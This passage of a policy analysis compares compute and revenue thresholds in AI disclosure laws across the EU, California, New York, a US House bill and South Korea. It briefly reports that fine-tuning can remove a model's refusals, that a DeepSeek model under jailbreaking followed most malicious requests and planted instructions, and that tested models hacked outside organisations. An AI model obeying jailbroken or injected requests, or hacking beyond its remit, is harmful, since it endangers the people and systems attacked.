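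If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the K2-sized model above, this fallback threshold is 30 times lower than the normal one. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore subject companies that build on its model to a stricter rule.

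The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It expects few modifications to qualify at present, which seems right, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. DeepSeek's distillation into Alibaba's model used far less than a third of the original compute, yet it made the model far better at mathematics. Fine-tuning can also remove an open model's learned refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still call such a change significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but a company applying that figure would conclude that it had no duties.

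The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The modified model has used 1.1 × 10^25 in total, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the original model is below that threshold, and the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so neither company has to notify anyone based on compute alone. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25.

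The Commission's guidelines do not address cases where several companies each add a small amount of compute to the same model. Suppose five firms successively modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and each uses 5 × 10^24. Together they increase its compute by 83%, but no single firm uses a third of the original compute. The first provider remains responsible for the model it released, but not for everything others later did to it.

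The Commission could argue that the last firm had released a significantly changed model, though other firms would have made most of the changes. Oddly, the case would be clearer if earlier firms had published no figures and the last one couldn't estimate them. The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 would then apply, and the last firm's 5 × 10^24 would make it a provider.

California and New York count the compute used for the original training run and for any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This total is easy to calculate when one company does all the work.

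When one company further trains another's model, it is unclear whose compute counts. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and neither company has done so alone. On a literal reading, the model would therefore have no frontier developer.

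A court could instead decide that the second company inherits the first one's compute. That would close the gap, but a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would also become a frontier developer and have to publish a model report and report incidents. The literal reading seems more likely because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person" used. Even so, Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

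| Original model | Another company adds | Modifier's position in the EU | Modifier's position in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Provider, without systemic risk | Not covered |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider by the one-third rule, though the total passes 10^25 | Not covered |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Probably not covered, though the total passes 10^26 |
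| 2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | Not a provider | Probably not covered |

The European rule is clearly better for large modifications, because it applies based on what the modifier did and doesn't require the modifier to have performed an entire frontier training run. Neither rule does much about small modifications that happen to be dangerous.

### Harm from small models

Some harmful uses of AI need so little compute that no workable threshold could cover them. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study by a RAND researcher, examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Such a model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach even the European threshold.

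Puri collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. Puri also identified the text, audio and images required for past disinformation, fraud, voice-cloning and fake-image campaigns, and measured how much computing a small model would need to produce them. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware.

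Lowering the thresholds would not help much. Puri measured the computing used for ordinary work, including protein-structure prediction, spam filtering and the transcription of customer calls. Each job used more than any of the harmful campaigns did. A threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would also cover hospitals, call centres and university laboratories.

Puri measured the computing needed to *run* models, whereas disclosure laws count the computing used to train them. The study also acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully. Most importantly, fraud and disinformation are mostly outside the American definition of catastrophic risk. The study is good evidence that compute thresholds can't deal with everyday misuse, as their defenders already accept, but it provides much less evidence about whether a small model could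 help to kill dozens of people.

### The argument from lag

Defenders of high thresholds answer most of these cases by arguing that efficient and distilled models usually follow a larger model that could already do the same things. If the larger model's developer had to test it and publish the results, governments and companies learned of the danger before the later models arrived.

A laboratory that distills another's models can overtake them, at least in some skills, if it also improves its architecture and runs its own reinforcement learning. K3's place on the programming leaderboard suggests that Moonshot did so. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to ABC News, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," but that is roughly true only of a laboratory that does nothing but copy.

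The lag in dangerous skills seems real but short. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for hacking. Ruberry reports that in September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. If Anthropic meant the first Mythos model, which it had given to selected organisations in April, the lead lasted about half a year at most. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to warn about its rival's models, but its claim is consistent with the Institute's estimate.

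Half a year is more useful against some threats than others. Software companies can find and patch many flaws in that time, especially if defenders get the stronger model first. Stockpiling vaccines or changing how laboratories screen DNA orders takes longer. Officials would also receive only one or two of the quarterly summaries of internal use that large developers must file.

The warning from a report on the larger model is also incomplete. The public can learn from it that a certain kind of attack has become possible, but not whether a particular copy still refuses dangerous requests or whether the copy's developer tested it. There is no warning if the first model to gain an ability was below the threshold, as a specialised biological model could be.

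The lag is a reason to prefer a lower threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to match it falls tenfold a year. Developers who catch up four to seven months later would need between 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Europe's threshold would cover their models as well as the first one, while the American threshold would cover only the first.

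## Foreign developers and models released from abroad

A foreign model can go unreported because it falls below every threshold, or because it meets one but its developer ignores the law from a country where the regulator has no power. Lawmakers can fix the first problem by lowering the thresholds or letting the regulator cover additional models by designation. Fixing the second requires leverage over the developer, such as local customers, assets or representatives.

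Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably trained with close to 10^25 operations, the European threshold, and far fewer than the American threshold. No American state law would cover K3 even if Moonshot were in San Francisco. K3 may well exceed the European threshold, in which case it matters whether Moonshot has notified the Commission and what the Commission can do if it hasn't.

Some American legislators have tried to cover cheap foreign models. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on computing in total in the previous year. CSIS thinks the figures are aimed at DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only about $6 million. These thresholds would cover DeepSeek, but Michigan would still have to enforce the law against a company based in Hangzhou.

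### Where each law applies

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In its questions and answers, the European Commission says a model is placed on the market when it is first made available there through an API (a connection for customers' software), a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission also counts internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A Chinese social network that ran its European feed on an unreleased model would probably be covered, but a company that used the same model only to help its researchers in Beijing would not.

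The AI Office questioned two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about models that hacked outside organisations during testing, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before its model goes on the market, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative must check that the provider has met its obligations and keep the technical documentation available to officials for ten years, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI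 Office why, so the Office can learn of possible violations even if the developer doesn't report them.

Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk. If a foreign developer estimates that its open model is just below the threshold, the AI Office may therefore have nobody in Europe to ask about the estimate.

Whether New York's law applies depends on where someone develops, deploys or operates the model. A foreign company selling a chatbot to New Yorkers is plainly covered if it meets the law's other tests. Coverage is less clear when users download a model's weights and run it themselves. If a Manhattan bank runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the bank is operating the model in New York, but the developer may have done nothing there and may not know the bank is using it.

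The definitions in California's SB 53 do not mention location, so read literally, the law covers even a laboratory in Hangzhou that has never dealt with an American, provided it has trained a large enough model. But California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't govern conduct elsewhere, and the US Constitution stops them from hearing a case against a company with no meaningful connection to the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians creates such a connection, though posting free weights on a website probably doesn't by itself.

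H.R. 9925, the pending federal bill, covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries, not trade within another country. The bill defines deployment as making a model available in such commerce for others to use, modify or copy, which includes downloadable weights as well as paid services. Unlike Europe's rules, the bill does not require a local representative. A large developer must register and name three contacts, but none of them has to be in the United States.

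South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent if they meet a size test, such as a million daily users in Korea or annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million). The agent's duties include submitting the results of the developer's safety work to the ministry. The size tests don't depend on training compute, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model and few Korean customers may owe safety duties without having to appoint an agent. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

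The table assumes that the foreign developer's model meets the compute test and any other risk conditions.

| Regime | Paid service for local customers | Model used only inside a foreign company | Free weights on a third party's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered, with a representative | Not covered, unless the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | Covered; a representative only if the model has systemic risk |
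| New York | Covered | Not covered if all the work is elsewhere | Arguably covered once someone runs the model in the state |
| California | Covered | Covered on a literal reading, but probably unenforceable | Unclear |
| H.R. 9925 | Covered | Not covered without a link to US commerce | Covered |
| South Korea | Covered, with an agent if the company is big enough | Not covered unless it affects the Korean market or users | Probably covered, but often with no agent |

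None of these laws clearly covers a powerful model that a Chinese company does not release and uses only in China. Better drafting would not help much, because nobody outside China could check whether the company had complied.

### Chinese laboratories and the financial tests

The American financial tests matter only for a developer that has passed 10^26 operations, and no Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have done so. If one did, its duties would depend heavily on who owned it.

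The best revenue figures for independent laboratories come from Z.ai and MiniMax, which both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish audited accounts. Z.ai's revenue was 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024, and MiniMax's was about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Both were far below California's $500 million revenue threshold, so either company would have been an ordinary frontier developer with no duty to publish a safety framework. These figures are reliable but old, and both companies were growing fast.

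H.R. 9925 would treat Z.ai differently. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2025, the company had about $87 million in revenue, above the bill's $50 million threshold, and spent about $600 million on research and development. If it kept spending at the rate of early 2025, its three-year total passed $1 billion around the middle of 2026. That would make it a large developer if all the spending counted.

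A foreign developer's spending might not all count towards the bill's $1 billion threshold, because the bill includes only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". When a Chinese company pays Chinese engineers and rents computing from a Chinese cloud, the spending has no obvious connection with American trade. The company could spend billions at home and still be below the threshold, while an American rival with the same budget would be above it. The revenue test has no such limit. Congress probably added the phrase to show that it had constitutional authority, but the phrase could favour foreign developers.

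Figures for private companies are much less reliable. In March 2025 DeepSeek published a theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, but said its real revenue was much lower because many people used its models free or at a discount. Press reports often give annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A laboratory whose monthly sales rose steadily from $5 million to $40 million over a year would end it with annualised revenue of $480 million, but would have taken in only about $270 million, which is the figure California would use.

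DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and California combines the revenue of companies under the same control. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported an outside estimate that High-Flyer's fees for 2025 could exceed $700 million. If that estimate is right, High-Flyer's fees from a good year in the Chinese stock market could make DeepSeek a large frontier developer under California law, assuming it had trained a frontier model.

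An AI laboratory inside a large technology group easily exceeds the revenue thresholds. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had revenue of 996 billion yuan (about $137 billion) in the year to March 2025. It files audited accounts with American regulators because its shares trade in New York. In 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. If a fifth of that went to developing models and counted as spending in American commerce, Alibaba would exceed H.R. 9925's highest spending threshold of $10 billion.

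Alibaba is easier to pursue than the independent laboratories because it has American investors and cloud customers to lose. A foreign developer's wealth is therefore a better guide to whether a regulator can influence it than to whether it is dangerous.

### How foreign developers have responded

Nearly every leading developer is based outside Europe, and most of the American ones have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Declining to sign is not a violation, and the law still binds companies that don't sign, but the AI Office has less information about them.

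Chinese model developers were also not among the roughly 190 organisations that by August 2026 had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) could identify only one Chinese signatory, the computer maker Lenovo. It suggests that the developers face pressure from both the EU and Beijing, which might restrict exports of their best models' weights if they made a serious push into Europe.

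It is not publicly known whether a Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia but did not name them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests are preliminary and may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative, but he has a commercial interest in saying so because his firm acts as one.

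There is even less public evidence from the United States. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have published a framework under California's law. New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies required to register. If no Chinese developers appear on the state's list of registered developers when it is published, that will prove little, because a laboratory below the compute or revenue threshold has no reason to register.

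Privacy law has a longer record of enforcement against foreign AI developers than disclosure law does. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, although Italians had been using its app. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads in February 2025, then resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) concludes that denying jurisdiction rarely works, but that regulators can do little to a foreign company that doesn't much value their market.

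Developers can also try to exclude a market by licence. Tencent has released several open models under licences that prohibit their use in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, though anyone in those places can still download the files. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the second company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. But that company has no access to the original training records, so it may have little to disclose.

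### What regulators can do without cooperation

Officials can test any model that its developer has released. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing unit, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

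CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and its choice of comparison models affects its results. But anyone can download the same weights and check those results. In similar work in Europe, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow tested distilled DeepSeek models with technical checks derived from the AI Act. The checks covered ordinary compliance rather than catastrophic risk. The models limited toxic content well but did poorly on cybersecurity and bias.

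According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. All five are American companies, and CAISI can test a Chinese model only after it is released. Testing also can't reveal how well a developer protects its unreleased models, what incidents it has had, or how much compute it used. The administration has told CAISI to pause public reports, so its results may no longer reach the public.

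Staffing limits how much testing the EU can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including DeepSeek.

The other approach is to act against companies that distribute the model. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, after DeepSeek failed to withdraw it voluntarily. Apple and Google have large European businesses, so they had to take the notice seriously. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes the tactic as promising but risky. A regulator could send a similar notice to a site that hosts model weights, but it would have to argue that a model is illegal content because its developer failed to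 file documents.

Removing an app stops most people from using it. Removing a model's weights from a site is much less effective, because users keep the copies they already have and other sites, including Alibaba's own ModelScope, can continue to host the files. The Commission's power to recall a model would therefore work well against a paid service but badly against a popular open model.

Cloud companies that sell access to foreign models are a better target, because they have local offices and paying customers. A law could require them to obtain the developer's test results, or run their own tests, before offering a model above some threshold. California's and New York's laws impose duties only on developers, as CSIS notes, so neither state can demand a report from a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model. H.R. 9925 has the same limitation. The *Section-by-Section Summary*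 describes emergency orders that would restrict a developer's own activities. The bill would make these orders the only federal means of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer were in China, the Commerce Secretary might be unable to enforce such an order.

Governments can also warn users. A bill in Congress would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Warnings have some value, but regulators fear that many businesses use Chinese models without knowing it, because the models are built into other software (Hodge, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, 2026).

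### Whether disclosure weakens domestic developers

If only domestic companies comply in practice, their foreign rivals avoid the cost of compliance. Critics of disclosure laws also argue that the published documents might help competitors, and that a country gains no safety by slowing its own developers while others catch up. The last objection is the most serious, because regulators would know less than before if a law shifted the lead to developers outside its reach.

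The direct cost looks small for the companies that bear most of it. If a very large developer under H.R. 9925 employed 50 people on compliance at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, or 0.6% of the $3.3 billion it must spend annually on AI to be in that tier. Developers can also redact trade secrets. Representative Scott Franklin defended the bill in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, saying that it covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

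Huxiu attributes European customers' shift toward Chinese models mainly to price and to the American export controls of June 2026, which cut off Fable 5 overnight. The Estonian company Floxy reduced its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. Disclosure rules don't seem to be the reason for the shift, since the cost of publishing a safety framework is negligible next to savings of that size. The export controls do support the critics on a different point, since they suggest that sudden restrictions on domestic models can send customers to foreign developers.

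Defenders of the laws reply that covering American developers still covers most of the danger, because new abilities usually appear in American models first. According to CSIS, the three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 all came from OpenAI and xAI. The list is good evidence about where the largest training runs happen, though compute estimates for Chinese models are uncertain and a secret run would not appear on it.

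But the first model with a dangerous ability may not be the one that someone misuses. A criminal has reason to wait a few months for an open model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and CAISI's results suggest that some Chinese models refuse far fewer.

Competition can also weaken safety where no disclosure law exists. *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes an internal document showing that in January 2025 the AI Office worried DeepSeek's success would lead rivals to cut corners on safety to release models faster. Disclosure makes such shortcuts harder to hide, at least for companies that comply.

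On balance, the competitive argument is weak against publication and incident reporting requirements, and stronger against rules that delay or block a release. It also supports applying the same duties to everyone who sells in a market, and holding local distributors responsible when the developer won't cooperate, rather than exempting domestic companies.

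## Combining tests, counting who is covered and updating the lines

Most of these laws use more than one test, and who is covered depends on whether "and" or "or" joins them. With "and", a law covers only developers that meet every test, so it leaves out any dangerous developer that falls short on even one. Using "or" leaves out only the dangerous developers that meet none of the tests, but it also brings in every harmless developer that meets at least one.

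Suppose 10 out of 100 developers could cause a catastrophe. A compute test catches 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 harmless developers, and a revenue test catches 7 of the 10 and 18 of the 90. If the two tests' errors are independent, a law that covers only developers who meet both tests catches five or six dangerous developers and about two harmless ones. A law that covers developers who meet either test catches about nine dangerous developers and 25 harmless ones.

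Real compute and revenue tests overlap more than those in the example, because large training runs are expensive and the companies that pay for them usually have customers. Covering only developers that meet both tests therefore misses fewer dangerous developers than in the example, and covering those that meet either test adds fewer. The developers that meet only one test are mostly unusual cases, such as a well-funded laboratory with no products.

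Joining the tests with "and" also makes the law easier to evade, because a developer can escape it by failing only the easiest test to fail, rather than all of them as it would have to under "or".

A model can enter Europe's top tier either by compute or by designation. In California, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and the revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The upper tiers of H.R. 9925 combine compute, revenue and spending tests, and all three must be met. Anthropic's 2026 proposal covers developers that exceed the compute threshold and meet either of two financial tests.

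The tiers in SB 53 and H.R. 9925 reduce the drawback of joining tests with "and", because a frontier developer that fails a financial test still has duties, though lighter ones. LawAI, a legal research group, recommended this kind of design in its comments on California's draft policy report. The group called compute an excellent initial filter but wanted lawmakers to pair it with tiers, exemptions and more than one definition.

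When a law exempts companies based on "either" of two thresholds, it may cover only those above both. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the outline behind its 2025 suggestions, would exempt start-ups "based on either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". If being below one threshold is enough for an exemption, the law covers only companies above both. If a company must be below both to be exempt, the law covers any company above at least one. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on R&D and has no revenue is exempt on the first reading and covered on the second.

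"Or" seems the better choice for light duties, such as reporting serious incidents, because a harmless developer loses little by being included. The case for "and" is stronger where the duties are expensive.

### Five cases under four tests

The cases below are invented, but the earlier sections contain real developers that resemble most of them.

- A leading laboratory has trained a model with 10^27 operations and released it worldwide. Over three years it has taken in $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI.
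- A well-funded laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It spends $1.5 billion a year and has no revenue.
- A small foreign company has released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, and people download it everywhere.
- A start-up has used a closed model's answers to train its own model, with 4 × 10^24 operations, and sells access in America and Europe.
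- A large firm that spends $2 billion a year on AI research has added 1.2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model that took 3.8 × 10^25, the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It sells the result in both markets.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU rules | H.R. 9925 | Anthropic's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Large frontier developer | Systemic-risk duties | Very large frontier developer | Covered |
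| Well-funded laboratory without revenue | Ordinary frontier developer | No duties while the model stays in-house | Ordinary frontier developer | Covered, because of its spending |
| Foreign open-weight model | Not covered | Basic duties, reduced for open models | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up's distilled model | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large firm modifying an open model | Not covered | Not a provider by the one-third rule | Not covered | Covered |

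The four tests agree only on the leading laboratory. The well-funded laboratory is a case for joining tests with "or", because only Anthropic's proposal, which does so, puts it under full duties. Europe's AI Act leaves it out for a different reason, because the Act regulates what companies put on the market and this laboratory has put nothing on the market.

Only Europe's rules cover the foreign open model and the distilled one, and they require little of either. A copyright policy and a summary of training data provide almost no information about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In practice, the heavier duties would probably apply to either model only if the Commission designated it. Anthropic's lower compute line wouldn't cover them, because both models are below 10^25 too.

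The lower line does affect the large firm. Its own training uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above 10^25, so it meets Anthropic's compute test regardless of who is credited with the original model's compute. In Europe, the same training is just under a third of the original compute, so the firm remains a user of someone else's model.

The two American texts differ on bigger modifications. California probably would not cover a firm that took another company's model from 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, because the firm's own share of the computing is too small. H.R. 9925, the U.S. House bill, covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it counts the original training run in that quantity. The firm would find it harder to escape that definition, though the wording is also open to argument.

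### How many models are above each line

No model had passed the American line of 10^26 operations until early 2025. In the Epoch AI data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model released in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. By April 2025 they counted two public models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. In October, Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few above 10^26. A claim that none had passed it by then is probably based on an older count. All of these figures are outside estimates, and a model placed at 2 × 10^26 could actually be below the line.

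Kumar and Manning also forecast how many public models would exceed each line. They assumed that the world's AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, that 30–40% of it would go into training public models, and that developers would divide that share between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative counts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

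| Line | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

They checked the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every count from those years. Because they had fitted the method to data that included the same years, this is weaker support than a check on data not used for fitting.

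Comparing the forecast with later model counts is a fairer check, and so far the forecast for 10^26 looks high. The list that CSIS took from Epoch AI in May 2026 had three models above that threshold, which is the bottom of the range forecast for the end of 2025. This may be partly because reasoning training let developers improve their models without larger training runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

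But the true number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher than three. All three models on the list came from OpenAI and xAI. None came from Anthropic or Google, which compete with OpenAI for the top places on most benchmarks. Press coverage of New York's registration portal names Anthropic as a company that has to register, which it would have to do only if it had trained a model above 10^26. Developers have mostly stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate training compute, so a model can pass the line without appearing on any list, and nobody outside the laboratories can say how many are missing.

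Neither the counts nor the forecasts give the number of models that a law covers. As Kumar and Manning point out, the counts and forecasts include models released only in China, and perhaps video generators that the AI Act does not treat as general-purpose. They leave out modified models whose modifiers have their own duties, and unreleased models, which can make a company a frontier developer in the American states.

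There are far fewer companies than models, because each leading developer releases several models a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that SB 53 applies to only a handful of actors. California's duties attach mostly to companies, so ten new models from the same five developers mean ten more model reports to read but no more safety frameworks. In Europe, each new model above the line needs its own notification and risk assessment. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, or about one for every two models above 10^25 if the median forecast for the end of 2026 is right.

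### Bigger budgets and better algorithms

Training budgets and training methods are both improving, and they give opposite advice about where a compute line should go.

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a compute threshold stays fixed, more and more models pass it, including many that are far less capable than the best models of their time. A regulator that wants to keep covering only the leading developers has to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest runs grow.

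The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, and a tenfold annual fall is a reasonable working figure. If the compute threshold stays fixed, models with that capability begin to appear below it. A regulator that wants to keep covering the same dangerous capability has to lower the threshold.

The two policies would differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years. If both lines start at 10^26 operations in December 2026, the line that keeps pace with budgets would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 by December 2028, and the line that follows one fixed capability would fall to 10^24.

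Leaving the line at 10^26 operations avoids the choice but produces some of both errors. By December 2028, the law would cover many more models than it does now, and a model trained with just under 10^26 operations could do what would have required 10^28 in December 2026.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the law is for. A law aimed at a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, should lower its threshold even if other models have become much stronger. A law aimed at new abilities that nobody has prepared for can raise it, because those abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs. There is less reason to lower the threshold for an ability once society has learned to defend against it, as with a hacking skill that relied on flaws since fixed.

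Lowering the line also has a practical limit. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million today and would cost well under $1 million in two years. A line there would cover so many start-ups and university groups that no regulator could read all their reports. At some point the line has to stop falling, even as the same capability takes less compute, and something else, such as testing and designation, has to cover the models below it.

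### Who can move the lines

| Regime | Who decides | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Up or down | When technology requires it |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Up or down | Advice every year, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| H.R. 9925 | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years |

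The European Commission can change the 10^25 line with a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. This is the most flexible of the three arrangements, and Kumar and Manning stress that it allows the Commission to raise or lower the line. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and its stated aim is for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. That could mean the line should be raised as the leading models use more compute, or lowered as training methods improve. The Commission has so far left it at 10^25.

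An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly lists the change among the concessions made to opponents.

According to the California Legislature, the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and should cover the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the department must consider the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, along with similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. Europe's 10^25 threshold may not count as an international standard, since it is one jurisdiction's statute. The department could still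 consider it under the broader instruction to reflect technological developments.

Advice also takes time to become law. New California laws normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would probably apply from January 2028 at the earliest. At the working rate, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen another tenfold by then.

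H.R. 9925 lets an official update its lines, but the official may only raise the compute line, not lower it. When setting each line, the official must consider algorithmic efficiency, hardware, development costs and inflation. Most of these are reasons to raise a line, but algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower the compute line. An official who concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous could only leave the line where it was and ask Congress for a new law.

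The bill's reviews would have the same bias. The official must publish a decision at least every two years on whether an increase is warranted, but need not decide whether the line is too high. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A decent argument for limiting the official to increases is that developers can plan a training run without fearing that an agency will extend the law to cover it. But the bill would also stop states from adding their own catastrophic-risk duties, so only Congress could correct a line that was too high.

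LawAI thinks whoever updates a threshold needs information as well as authority, and all three regimes are weak on information. None of them routinely collects compute figures or test results for models below the line, which an official would need before lowering it. Officials will get plenty of evidence about harmless models above the line, so unless this imbalance is corrected, raising the line will look better supported than lowering it.

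### A line that moves with the largest run

A law can also define the line relative to the largest training run so far, so that it moves without an amendment. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute is subject to extra reporting.

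They forecast that this rule, which uses a tenfold band, would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of roughly 6 to 35. A narrower band, which reaches down to about a third of the largest run, would cover a median of six to eight.

The 14 to 16 models are a yearly count, so they can't be compared directly with the 165 models forecast above 10^25, which is a running total. From 2025 to 2028, the tenfold band would cover about 60 new models, compared with 81 for the fixed American line at 10^26 and about 140 for a fixed line at 10^25. The main advantage of this relative line is that the workload stays steady.

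Setting the line at a tenth of the largest training run has serious drawbacks for a disclosure law. One company's decision to train a larger model can release all its rivals from reporting. If the largest run rises from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, the line rises from 10^26 to 10^27, and a developer whose next model takes 9 × 10^26 operations no longer has to report on it, even though the model is just as dangerous as it would have been under the old line.

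The regulator also has to know how large the largest run is. If the xAI run that observers estimated at 10^26 to 10^27 was the largest at the time, the line would have been somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26, depending on which estimate the regulator used. A secret run would not move the line, though a regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the leading developers to report their totals.

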